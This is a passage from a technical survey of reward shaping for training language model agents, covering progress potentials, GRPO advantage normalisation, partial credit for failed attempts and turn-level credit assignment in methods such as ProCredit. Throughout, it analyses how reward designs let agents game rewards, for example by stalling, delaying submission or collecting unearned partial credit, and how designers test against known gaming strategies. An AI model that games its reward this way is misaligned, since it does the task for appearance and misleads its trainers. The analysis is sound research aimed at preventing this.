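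More training or exploration can overcome misleading guidance, because the agent will eventually find that reaching the goal gives more reward. But they can make gaming worse, because a more capable agent finds the undeserved reward more reliably. Measuring distance along the path instead of in a straight line fixes both problems here. Under GTAGym's formula, the agent in the dead end would get no reward, because 1 − 17/14 is negative and clips to 0. The cap of 0.3 also limits how much an agent could gain from any remaining error in the distance.

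### Counting the checks that pass

Most tasks for language model agents have no geometry, but they often come with a list of checks, such as a test suite. The simplest potential is then

Φ = (checks that pass now) / (all checks),

so d is the number of checks that still fail. This needs nothing beyond the verifier's own tests, and Ma and colleagues use a fraction of this kind in *ProCredit* to assign credit to single turns.

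The number of failing checks can be a poor measure of the remaining work. A wrong date format might cause thirty tests to fail when a one-line fix would correct it, while hours of cleaning data might not make any test pass until the agent writes the final table. Hu and colleagues object that the fraction of checks passed covers only what the final tests examine and does not register lost progress. The second objection applies to a fraction computed once, at the end of the rollout. If the designer recomputes it after every turn, it falls whenever the agent breaks something that a test covers.

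Some checks also pass before the agent has done anything. In Fiatlux, for instance, the success conditions for many parts of the task include that the robot is standing, which is true at the start. For evaluation, Bushuyeu and colleagues therefore measure partial progress as

(c_max − c₀) / (n − c₀), clipped to the range 0 to 1,

where n is the number of conditions, c₀ is the number that hold at the start, and c_max is the largest number that held together at any moment. If three of five conditions hold at the start, meeting a fourth is worth 0.5 instead of 0.2.

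This correction does not remove all the unearned credit. A policy that only commands the robot to hold its standing pose got half the available progress on carrying the old bulb to the disposal crate. Its weighted score over all twelve parts was 0.086. GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's robot control model, which Bushuyeu and colleagues used without further training, scored 0.088. Neither completed any part. Because c_max records the best moment of an attempt, a condition that comes true briefly and by accident counts in full. A training reward based on the number of conditions currently met would remove that credit when the condition stopped holding.

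### Stages that depend on one another

Counting checks ignores the order in which the work has to happen. Hu and colleagues build the order into the potential for their training environment, *TEV*. They divide each workflow into stages, give each stage v a weight w_v, with the weights adding up to 1, and list the stages that it depends on. A program scores each stage between 0 and 1 by comparing the agent's files with the correct result. The potential is

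Φ(s) = Σ w_v × (lowest score among v and all its direct and indirect prerequisites).

One of their tasks is to build a clean sales warehouse (a database for analysis) from six months of messy retail data. Each of the task's nine stages describes a property of the output: whether the database is readable, its table structure, the tables describing things such as customers and products, the fact table of individual transactions, the normalisation of the data, the links between tables, the aggregates (totals computed from the transactions), a quality report and a summary. For tables of records, the score combines how many of the agent's records are correct with how many of the correct records the agent has. For numbers, it allows a stated tolerance.

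Suppose the aggregates have a weight of 0.1. An agent computes them correctly from the raw files, so they score 1, but its fact table is wrong and scores 0. The lowest score among the aggregates and their prerequisites is then 0, so the aggregates add nothing to Φ. If the fact table scores 0.6 and the other prerequisites score at least that, the aggregates add 0.06. Without this rule, the agent would earn the full 0.1 for totals that do not match its own database.

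The rule also makes the potential coarser. The 192 warehouse attempts ended at only six levels of potential: 0.05, 0.26, 0.69, 0.78, 0.90 and 1. At 0.26, the agent had partly loaded every table. At 0.69, it had completed the table structure and the fact table. Improving the aggregates while the fact table is still wrong may leave Φ unchanged. When the agent later repairs the fact table, that one turn receives the reward for all the correct work that the rule had not yet counted.

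Computing this potential requires the correct result of every stage. Hu and colleagues have these results because, for each task, a program first generates the correct data and the workflow, then damages the input files and records the damage. A company with a damaged database has no such answer key, so a designer would have to write the stage checks by hand. Hu and colleagues also test each potential against a set of known gaming strategies.

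Because the stages describe output files, not commands, two agents that reach the same files by different routes get the same potential. The weights are still a choice, so a rise from 0.69 to 0.78 does not mean the agent has done another 9% of the work.

### Matching a reference solution

For a mathematical proof, there are no files to compare and no obvious stages, but there may be a worked solution. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, extract from it a list of *reasoning points*, which are intermediate results such as a lemma that later steps can use without repeating its proof. The last point is the final answer. Their measure is

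φ(s) = number of reference points that the agent has reached so far,

and the reward for a segment of reasoning is the increase in φ. Dividing by the total number of points n gives a potential between 0 and 1, with d as the number of points still missing.

Simply counting the points reached would penalise solutions that differ from the reference. Suppose the reference solution has five points, the last of which is the final answer. An agent that reaches the first four and then fails scores 4, while an agent that reaches the final answer by a different proof, without reaching the other points, scores 1. Fu and colleagues avoid this with a rule they call *shortcutting*, which also counts a point as reached once the agent has reached every point that depends on it. All the other points lead to the final answer, so the second agent scores 5.

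Shortcutting credits a different route only when it rejoins the reference, so an attempt one step from finishing an unusual proof can still score 0. The measure also never falls. This suits mathematics, where proving one lemma does not undo another, but it would be wrong for the database agent, which can delete a table it has already built.

The number of points determines how closely the agent has to follow the reference solution. If every word of the solution is a point, training comes close to imitation. The measure becomes the ordinary outcome reward if the final answer is the only point. Between these extremes, the designer needs a way to recognise the same intermediate result in different words. Fu and colleagues use a language model for this when exact matching is not possible.

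They also checked the measure against the agent's actual chance of success. They gave the agent longer and longer parts of the reference solution and had it continue from there. If the measure tracks progress, it should rise with the success rate of these continuations. They used this test to choose the instructions for the language model that does the matching. The chosen instructions gave a rank correlation of 0.856 between the measure and the success rate, compared with 0.768 for a standard set. In principle, a designer could apply the same test to any distance for which the agent can start from partly finished work, but the test gives no information at points where the agent always fails.

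### What normalisation changes

Dividing by the starting distance makes full progress worth 1 on any route, so tasks of different sizes are comparable. Without this, a failed walk that covers 99 of 100 metres would earn 99, while a successful one would earn 100 plus an outcome reward of 1, so success would add little. Bushuyeu and colleagues give the further reason that a lucky starting position should not outscore an unlucky one. However, each step earns less on a longer task. Ten metres are worth 0.1 on a 100-metre route and 0.01 on a one-kilometre route.

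In group-relative training, this scaling makes no difference when every rollout in a group fails and all of them start from the same state, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. It matters in groups that contain a success, because it changes the size of the progress rewards relative to the fixed outcome reward.

When the starting distance is very small, small movements cause large swings in the potential. Fiatlux uses a minimum divisor of one millimetre, which prevents division by zero but not these swings. If the ladder started one centimetre from its target, a nudge of five millimetres would change its potential by 0.5. The formula does not work for removing the old bulb, because the bulb starts in the socket and progress means moving it away. Bushuyeu and colleagues use d/(10 cm) here, clipped at 1, so the potential stops rising once the bulb is ten centimetres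 from the socket.

Clipping discards information outside its range. In the wall example, the straight-line distance stays at or above its starting value for the first five steps of the open route, so a potential clipped at 0 stays at 0 for those steps, while each step into the dead end still earns 0.17. If the distance is the path length instead, clipping removes the penalty for entering the dead end and the reward for leaving it. The guarantee still holds because a clipped potential is still a potential, but the agent gets no guidance where the clipped potential is constant.

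The choice of where the potential is zero also affects learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used Φ = −d/d₀, which runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal and is 1 lower than the potential used so far, Φ = 1 − d/d₀. With γ = 0.99, their potential gives an agent +0.01 per step for standing still at the start, because γΦ − Φ is positive when Φ is negative. With Φ = 1 − d/d₀, standing still gives no reward at the start and a negative reward closer to the goal. With γ = 1, standing still gives no reward with either potential.

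The first version also rewards dying. Lava ends the rollout and the terminal potential is 0, so stepping into lava from halfway earns about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Dying is still never optimal, but an agent has not learned this at the start of training, and the straight-line potential caused more than twice as many deaths early on. Adding 1 to the potential turns the reward for dying into a penalty, but it also penalises the final step into the goal by nearly 1. This change did not fix the shortest-path runs that had got stuck in loops.

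Normalisation puts each subgoal on a scale from 0 to 1, but it does not determine how much each subgoal is worth relative to the others. Bushuyeu and colleagues set the maximum progress rewards by hand: 5 for placing the ladder, 10 for bringing the fresh bulb to the socket, 5 for removing the old bulb and 10 for taking it to the crate. A robot that puts the ladder in place earns 7 in total, 5 for progress and a bonus of 2. A robot that ignores the ladder and carries the fresh bulb 80% of the way to the socket could earn 8, even though it cannot reach the fixture. If the bulb's progress depended on the ladder, as it would under Hu and colleagues' rule, the second robot would earn nothing for carrying the bulb.

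## Partial credit for failed attempts: keeping the final potential

The terminal potential must be zero for the guarantee to hold, but this removes the partial credit that made progress rewards attractive in the first place. With γ = 1, the shaped return of a rollout is then

success − λΦ(s₀),

where success is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so the second term is the same for all of them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes it. The standard deviation doesn't change either when every reward shifts by the same amount. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this as a lemma for any constant that all rollouts of a problem share. The advantages are therefore exactly those of the outcome reward, and a group with no successes still leaves the policy unchanged. This applies to training that gives each rollout a single advantage; methods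 that credit single turns can still use the rewards along the way.

Choosing another constant as the terminal potential does not help. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general requirement that the term left over at the end of a rollout must not depend on the agent's actions. Such a term cannot separate an attempt that completed three stages from one that completed none, so training on whole-rollout scores cannot keep the strict guarantee and also grade failed attempts by progress.

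### The score that results

Several recent methods for language models choose graded failures. Hu and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and Fu and colleagues all keep the final potential and acknowledge that this departs from the theorem. With γ = 1 and a potential that starts at zero, the whole score of a rollout that ends in state s_T is

score = success + λΦ(s_T).

Ma and colleagues use λ = 0.5, compared with Hu and colleagues' 0.25, and count only the checks that fail in the initial state, so the potential starts at zero. Risking a change in the best policy in return for faster learning predates language model agents. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also left terminal potentials above zero for this reason.

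An attempt can reach a final potential of 1 and still fail. In one group of rollouts that Hu and colleagues recorded, the agent built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. That rollout scores 0.25, the maximum for a failed attempt.

### What the kept potential preserves

Ma and colleagues prove that any passing rollout outscores any failing one. A passing rollout scores 1 + λ, because passing every check also gives it a final potential of 1, and a failing one scores at most λ. The margin is at least 1 for any value of λ, so an agent can't raise its score on a single attempt by giving up success for partial progress.

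They also prove that a policy's expected score cannot exceed 1 + λ, and that a policy reaches that value only if it passes every time. If at least one such policy exists, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always pass, which are also the best policies under the outcome reward. Fu and colleagues prove the same for their count of reasoning points, under the same assumption.

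Both proofs by Ma and colleagues require every passing rollout to end with a potential of 1. Their potential meets this condition because it counts only checks that the verifier also runs. Hu and colleagues require the potential to equal 1 exactly when the verifier accepts the work. A potential based on a hand-written list of stages may be below 1 for a passing rollout. Suppose the verifier inspects only the sales summary, and an agent computes a correct summary without writing the intermediate tables that the stage checks require. If its final potential is 0.25, the attempt scores 1.06 at λ = 0.25, while a solution that also writes the tables scores 1.25. The attempt still scores higher than any failure, as every pass does when λ is below 1, but it earns less than another valid solution only because of its method.

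The assumption that some policy always passes is harder to judge. Ma and colleagues argue that it holds for their training tasks because AppWorld is deterministic and has a reference solution for each task. A policy that carried out these solutions would never fail. But the model in training doesn't see them, uses one set of weights for all tasks, and chooses its actions with some randomness. Their largest model still failed about a fifth of the standard test tasks after training.

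This would not matter if the terminal potential were zero, because the guarantee would then extend to the best policy the model can represent. When the final potential is kept, the guarantee covers only policies that always pass. The ranking of all other policies can change, and training has to choose among those policies.

### When the less successful policy wins

Let a policy pass with probability p, and let m be the average final potential of its failed attempts. Its expected score is

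p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λm.

Hu and colleagues use this to work out when a policy that passes less often can score higher. Call the two pass rates p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the lower. The comparison is most favourable to the less successful policy if its failures end almost complete and the other policy's failures end at zero. Even then, it can win only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is largest when p₁ is zero, where it equals λ/(1 + λ). The table gives the gap in pass rates below which the order can reverse.

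| λ | p₁ = 0 | p₁ = 0.5 | p₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and otherwise ends with a potential of 0. At λ = 0.25 its expected score is 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. Another policy never passes but always ends with a potential of 0.9, so its score is higher, at 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The first policy would have to pass more than 18% of the time to score higher than the second.

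Whether this is a mistake depends on how useful unfinished work is. If a person can easily complete the last tenth of the database, the second policy may well be more useful, and λ sets the value of its partial work, so that a failure at 0.9 is worth 18% of a success. If an unfinished database is worthless, the reward ranks the wrong policy higher.

Policies that get further on failed attempts often have higher pass rates too, and then rewarding partial progress doesn't conflict with rewarding passes. The two conflict when the approach that sometimes passes is also the one that fails badly. For example, an agent might rebuild the whole database with one script, which occasionally succeeds and otherwise leaves nothing readable. A more cautious agent might work stage by stage and always run out of budget before the summary. The table shows that the risk is greatest at low pass rates, which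 is mainly where designers add progress rewards.

Hu and colleagues respond that they report only pass rates under the strict verifier and compare them with those of a run trained on the outcome reward alone, so any distortion would show in the results. This comparison would reveal a distortion large enough to lower the overall pass rate, but gains on other tasks could hide a reversal on a few.

The same calculation applies to other forms of partial credit, sometimes with worse results. In GTAGym, only failed walks earn the partial credit of up to 0.3, so a success is worth 1 instead of 1.3. Leaving aside the penalty for long rollouts, the ranking of two agents can reverse when their success rates differ by less than 0.3, compared with 0.23 if successes also earned the credit. Fu and colleagues count the reference points an agent reaches, the last of which is the answer. An agent that always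 reaches the first four of five points but never the answer scores 4, while one that finds the answer 70% of the time and otherwise reaches nothing averages 3.5. Their score is equivalent to the formula above with λ = n − 1 for n points, so the limit on the gap is 0.8 for five points and rises with every point the designer adds. They correctly prove that the optimal policies stay the same, but this gives little protection when a model is far from optimal.

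### Groups in which every rollout fails

In a group with no successes, the score reduces to λΦ(s_T). GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and both are proportional to λ:

Aᵢ = (λΦᵢ − λ × mean of Φ) / (λ × standard deviation of Φ) = (Φᵢ − mean of Φ) / (standard deviation of Φ).

The weight λ cancels out. The eight failed attempts at the database job ended with potentials between 0 and 0.75, and they get the same advantages, from −1.29 to 1.81, whether λ is 0.25 or 0.0025. The outcome reward doesn't affect this update, so the proxy distance is the entire objective.

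If the best of the eight attempts had gone on to finish and submit the job, it would get an advantage of 2.63 at λ = 0.25, and the seven failures would get between −0.53 and −0.22. Training would then discourage all seven failures, but less strongly for those that made more progress. Without a success, training strongly reinforces the best failure, including whatever it did that made it fail.

Wang (2026) derives this cancellation in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* and states that it requires the progress term to vary more within the group than any other reward term, such as a penalty for invalid commands, and more than the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator. Wang tested the prediction on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, by rewarding the agent for accurately predicting its next observation. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.01 did not consistently change the size of the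 advantages. The success rate ended at 1% or less in all three runs.

That reward depended on the agent's own predictions, which creates other problems, but Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same insensitivity to λ with a fixed formula. Yu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and subtracted a penalty of up to λ for long answers. When every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest therefore scored best. Within 40 training steps, accuracy fell from about 72% to 5.5% at λ = 0.1, 8% at 0.3 and zero at 0.5. GRPO treats any reward term that varies among failures in the same way, whether it is a length penalty or a progress reward.

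Keeping the final potential helps only when the attempts in a failed group end at different potentials, because otherwise there is no difference in progress to compare. In Ma and colleagues' training runs, attempts differed in progress in 54.9% of all-fail groups for the 4-billion-parameter model and 38.6% for the 9-billion-parameter one.

### Is an exact potential a sufficient defence?

Hu and colleagues accept that the potential is the objective in these groups. They argue that this is safe in their case only because Φ measures exact progress towards a known correct result. They use an environment only if it passes automatic tests. The potential must be zero for the untouched files and for 14 known gaming strategies, and it must rise steadily to 1 along a reference solution. The program that computes the potential must share no code with the verifier.

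These tests are a good defence against credit for work the agent has not done. If Φ rises only when more of the output is correct, an agent cannot earn credit with an empty summary file. But the reversal in the worked example occurs even when the potential is exact. The policy that always reaches 0.9 really does complete nine-tenths of the job by the designer's weights, and it still earns more reward on average than one that sometimes finishes.

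"Exact" also describes how well the files match the answer key, which may differ from how close the agent is to passing. The potential rises along the reference solution, but agents can try to solve the task another way. One agent might complete three stages using a method that makes the fourth impossible, while another completes two and could finish with a few more turns. Counting stages ranks the first agent higher. Researchers can check how close partly finished attempts are to passing by resuming them and measuring how often they succeed, as Fu and colleagues did for mathematical proofs.

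An inexact measure doesn't always do damage. When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy after 40 steps was 73.6%. With a reward for correctly formatted wrong answers, it was 74.5%. Yu's explanation is that padding and tidy formatting leave the answer intact, whereas a very short response omits it. These were single short runs, so they don't show that such rewards are safe. They do suggest checking, for any proxy, whether the easiest way for a failed attempt to score well removes something that a success needs.

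### Limiting the distortion

A smaller λ narrows the range of pass rates in which the order can reverse. At λ = 0.05, the largest possible gap is just under 0.05. A smaller λ also weakens the influence of progress in groups that contain a success. But it changes nothing in all-fail groups if training divides by the standard deviation, and on hard tasks most groups may be all-fail. Hu and colleagues never tuned their value of 0.25.

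The weight λ regains its effect if training subtracts the group's mean but skips the division. The best of the eight failed database attempts then gets an advantage of 0.11 at λ = 0.25 and 0.011 at λ = 0.025. The lone success in the other version of the group gets 1.04 at λ = 0.25. Skipping the division prevented the collapse in both studies. Yu's model ended at 71.8% instead of 8%, and Wang's agent reached 51.6%, close to the 52.6% of a matching run with no prediction reward. Hu and colleagues also describe subtracting the mean in their training recipe and don't mention the division, so λ probably matters in their runs even though it cancels in the GRPO formula they analyse.

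Many training systems use the optimiser Adam, which rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. If early batches contain only failed groups, Adam could still largely undo the effect of a small λ.

Another option is to fade out the progress term so that training ends on the outcome reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the shaping reward so that the guarantee holds by the end of training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developers of the language model Kimi K2.5 gave extra rewards for running sub-agents in parallel and for having them finish. They reduced both weights to zero during training to keep the model from earning reward by starting needless sub-agents. The survey notes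 that the company published too little detail for others to reproduce the method.

It is difficult to time the fade. In one of Wang's runs, λ fell gradually from 0.1 to zero, but the agent's performance had already started to fall when λ was still about 0.07. It did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, when the prediction reward was almost gone. A faster schedule that finished before the downturn left the agent with a 40% success rate. Fading too early can also hurt performance. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compared schedules for an extra reward on the quality of reasoning in question answering. A straight-line decline did worst, lowering accuracy by 2.35 percentage points on average, apparently because the extra signal faded too soon.

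In groups where every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation makes it almost impossible to fade the term out gradually. Wang's software adds 10⁻⁶ to the denominator, so the advantages of the eight database attempts would stay near full size until λ had fallen to a few millionths. A designer who wants a gradual fade has to drop the division or shrink the advantages of these groups after normalisation.

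Setting the final potential back to zero restores the full guarantee. In training on whole-rollout scores, this has the same effect as setting λ to zero, so it makes sense once most groups contain a success. Before then, it would again leave the hardest tasks with no training signal. Discarding all-fail groups kept Yu's model at 75.4%, but it has a similar drawback for a progress reward, since it would throw away the groups that the reward was meant to make useful.

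Besides its drawbacks, keeping the final potential may help less than expected. When Ma and colleagues added it to the whole-rollout score and changed nothing else, the results did not reliably beat plain GRPO. Their gains came from crediting progress to the turn in which it happened.

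## Assigning credit to single turns

A whole-rollout score gives every turn the same credit, whether the turn completed a stage or broke one. To credit single turns, training can use the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end of the rollout. A turn then gets no credit for progress that came before it. The behavior this encourages depends on how the designer converts the potential into a reward for each turn.

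### Three ways to pay for progress

The designer can reward the change in potential that a turn causes, the level of the potential after every turn, or any improvement on the best potential so far. Suppose the database agent has completed three of its four stages, so Φ = 0.75. The table shows the rewards it would receive from then on with γ = 1 and λ = 1, excluding the outcome reward.

| What the agent does next | Change | Level | Best so far |
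|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the last stage and submits (2 turns) | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Waits for 60 turns | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Undoes and redoes the third stage 30 times (60 turns) | 0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Deletes the database and submits (2 turns) | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent is rewarded each turn for its current level of progress, waiting for 60 turns earns 45, while finishing earns 3 even with the outcome reward included. Finishing would earn more only if the weight λ were below about 0.023. An agent that had completed all four stages would also earn the most by delaying submission of the finished database until the last turn of its budget, collecting 1 per turn in the meantime.

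Designers who reward an agent for how close it is to the goal have to add rules to stop it from collecting rewards nearby without going there. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moving between street panoramas received a fraction of the goal reward once it came within 200 metres of the goal, and the fraction grew as it got closer. The designers rewarded each panorama only once, and only if the agent was getting closer. A longer route could still earn slightly more, so they reported only the rewards for arriving.

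Penalizing the agent at every turn for its remaining distance to the goal has the opposite effect. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) uses such a penalty in a grid world and notes that the constant part of the penalty can favour ending the episode early. This does no harm in its task, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach the goal, because reaching the goal is the only way to finish early. The database agent, however, can submit at any time. If it receives a penalty of 1 − Φ at every turn, the six-turn rollout that finished the job accumulates 2.25 in penalties and ends with a total of −1.25, so the agent does better by giving up and submitting immediately, for a total of −1.

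Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, pay for improvement on the best distance so far. They trained a simulated robot hand to move tool-shaped objects into a series of target poses, with the reward

max(d* − d, 0),

where d* is the smallest distance to the current target that the hand has reached. After each improvement, d* falls to the new distance. The payments for one target therefore add up to the starting distance minus the smallest distance reached, however often the hand moves back and forth. Holding the tool near the target earns nothing either, which was the reason for the design.

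The total reward depends only on the best point the agent reaches during the attempt, so later damage doesn't reduce it. A database agent that reaches 0.75 and then deletes everything keeps its 0.75. Repairing the damage earns nothing until the agent passes its old record. In SimToolReal, dropping the object, the worst kind of damage, ends the episode and forfeits all later rewards. A designer who uses this reward for an agent with a command line would need a similar penalty. The trained policy worked well on real tools, but Kedia and colleagues' ablations vary the training algorithm and the value network, so its success is not evidence that this form of reward is better than the others.

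Best-so-far rewards do have the advantage of not penalizing detours. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) aims for the same advantage by rewarding a robot arm for every reduction in distance, with no extra penalty for retreat, so that it can move around obstacles. On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to circle, as the bicycle agent did. The full reward also penalizes the current distance at every step, which discourages circling unless the weight on progress is large. Rewarding the change in potential handles detours more simply, because the agent loses reward when it moves away and regains the same amount when it returns.

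### When the discount does not match

That refund is exact only if the shaping reward and the return use the same discount factor. Many implementations pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and then discount the sum. Suppose γ = 0.95, and an agent with no completed stages completes one and undoes it on the next turn. The loss comes a turn later, so it counts for less:

0.25 − 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

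With the correct form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the two rewards are 0.2375 and −0.25, and their discounted sum is 0.2375 − 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.

The leftover for a single step is the plain difference minus the correct shaping reward:

[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

Over a rollout of n steps, this adds up to

(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ)].

The mismatch is therefore a small level reward for time spent at high potential, with early turns counting most. Repeating the loop above forever would earn only 0.128, so this incentive is much weaker than a full level reward. Over long tasks, delayed damage is a bigger worry. If the agent gains 0.25 from a shortcut that it has to undo 60 turns later, the discounted loss is only 0.012 at the time of the gain, and the agent keeps 95% of the reward. With γ = 1, the loss cancels the gain completely.

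### How ProCredit scores a turn

ProCredit, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, rewards the change in potential, with γ = 1. During training, it reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn in which the agent uses a tool. The potential Φₜ after turn t is the fraction of the initially failing checks that now pass, and the turn's reward is λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.5.

Each turn then gets the sum of two advantages. The first is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole-rollout score, success + λΦ_T, where T is the last turn. It is the same for every turn in the rollout. The second starts from the return-to-go,

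Gₜ = success + λ(Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁),

and subtracts the mean return-to-go over all turns of all the group's rollouts, without dividing by a standard deviation. As a result, the advantages of two consecutive turns differ by exactly the progress reward of the earlier one.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the alarm-clock task, adding a successful attempt, C, to the two failures described earlier, A and B. The three checks require the wake-up alarm to be set for 06:00 and the alarms named Gym and Work to be off. The whole-rollout advantages for A, B and C are −0.776, −0.353 and 1.129.

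| Attempt | Turn | Φ after the turn | Return-to-go | Turn advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the list | 0 | 0 | −0.667 | −1.443 |
| A | Declares the job done | 0 | 0 | −0.667 | −1.443 |
| B | Reads the list | 0 | 0.333 | −0.333 | −0.686 |
| B | Sets the time | 0.33 | 0.333 | −0.333 | −0.686 |
| B | Switches off Gym | 0.67 | 0.167 | −0.500 | −0.853 |
| B | Declares the job done | 0.67 | 0 | −0.667 | −1.019 |
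| C | Reads the list | 0 | 1.500 | 0.833 | 1.962 |
| C | Sets the time | 0.33 | 1.500 | 0.833 | 1.962 |
| C | Switches off Gym | 0.67 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1.795 |
| C | Switches off Work | 1 | 1.167 | 0.500 | 1.629 |
| C | Declares the job done | 1 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 1.462 |

In attempt B, training discourages the premature declaration more than the useful turns before it. Reading the list gets the same credit as setting the time, because the same amount of progress is still to come at both turns. ProCredit therefore gives more credit to every turn up to and including the one that made progress than to the turns after it.

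Without attempt C, the same formulas would give every turn of B a positive advantage, including 0.57 for declaring the job done while an alarm was still on. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the whole-rollout term at full size even in a group with no successes, and here that term outweighs the turn term. Turn-level credit reduces but does not eliminate the reinforcement of the mistake that made the best attempt fail.

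### Results at three model sizes

Ma and colleagues trained models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 AppWorld tasks, in groups of eight rollouts, with three training runs per method. They tested the models on AppWorld's standard test and on a harder test that includes unfamiliar applications. They trained separately on 52 tasks from ToolSandbox, a set of conversational tasks with milestones, and tested on others from the same set. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

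| Test | Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, standard | GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| | Best of four outcome-only methods | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| | ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| AppWorld, harder | GRPO | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| | Best of four outcome-only methods | 49.1 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| | ProCredit | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |
| ToolSandbox | GRPO | 81.0 | 85.7 | 89.9 |
| | ProCredit | 84.5 | 89.3 | 92.3 |

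ProCredit has the highest average in every column, but only the lead at 4 billion parameters is convincing. At the larger sizes, it beats the best outcome-only method by 0.2 to 1.4 points, less than the usual variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues attribute the shrinking lead to larger models having fewer groups in which every attempt fails, which leaves less information for progress rewards to add. ProCredit also leads on ToolSandbox at all three sizes, but each time by less than one of the 21 tasks.

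At the smallest size, the three methods whose learning curves Ma and colleagues compare had similar success on the training tasks, but ProCredit did better on tasks held out from training. After six hours of training on four processors, ProCredit completed 70.4% of the held-out development tasks and GRPO completed 62.0%, so ProCredit was still ahead when the time spent rerunning the checks was counted.

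### Which parts of the method mattered

On the standard AppWorld test, Ma and colleagues also varied how they assigned the same progress signal:

| Variant | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final progress in the whole-rollout score only | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Turns compared only with turns at the same set of passed checks | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Each turn's progress spread over its tokens | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
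| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit with γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Final progress alone did not reliably beat GRPO. The discount factor γ had the largest effect. Raising it from 0.95 to 1 added about 3, 10 and 13 points.

Ma and colleagues explain this by a *length tax*. When γ is below 1, each extra turn reduces how much later rewards add to every earlier turn's credit by a fraction 1 − γ, whatever the extra turn does. At γ = 0.95, the outcome reward adds 0.70 to the first turn's credit in a successful eight-turn rollout, but 0.46 in a sixteen-turn one. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit per turn 92% to 94% of the time. Recalculating credit for the same rollouts with γ = 1 reduced this to between 5% and 16%, around or below the 12.5% expected by chance in groups of eight.

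The models learned to take fewer turns. At γ = 0.95, rollouts were 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4 billion parameters and 20% shorter at 9 billion. On hard tasks, lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's average from 31.2 turns to 24.1 and its success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. Its success rate also fell from 78.7% to 64.8% on medium tasks and by 6.6 percentage points on easy ones, so the damage was not confined to tasks that needed many turns. Discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded lowered success by more than 4 percentage points at each of the two larger sizes but did not lower it at the smallest. This supports the explanation that discounting penalizes longer rollouts, because in those groups the whole-rollout advantages are zero and the turn term is the only signal.

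The discounted variant also has the mismatch described above, because it discounts plain differences. Correcting the mismatch would not remove the length tax, which comes mainly from discounting the outcome reward. The experiment introduced both problems at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from each.

### Earlier progress as a baseline

Rearranging the return-to-go makes it clearer what crediting progress to single turns changes:

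Gₜ = (success + λΦ_T) − λΦₜ₋₁.

The part in brackets is the whole-rollout score, which is the same for every turn. Only λΦₜ₋₁, the potential before the turn, varies between turns. It is already fixed when the agent chooses its action, so it acts as a *baseline*. Subtracting it changes how noisy the training signal is, but not its average direction.

The reason is that probabilities add up to 1. Policy-gradient training multiplies the credit for an action a by ∇log π(a|h), the change in the model's weights that makes the action more likely after history h. If the credit is a number b that doesn't depend on the action, the average update is

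Σ π(a|h) ∇log π(a|h) b = b ∇Σ π(a|h) = b ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible actions. Making every action more likely at once is impossible, so on average the pushes cancel. This holds even if the agent can't see Φₜ₋₁, as long as its choice depends only on what it has seen. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this argument to prove that, with γ = 1, rewarding differences in potential amounts to subtracting a baseline. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, and that it can increase the variance.

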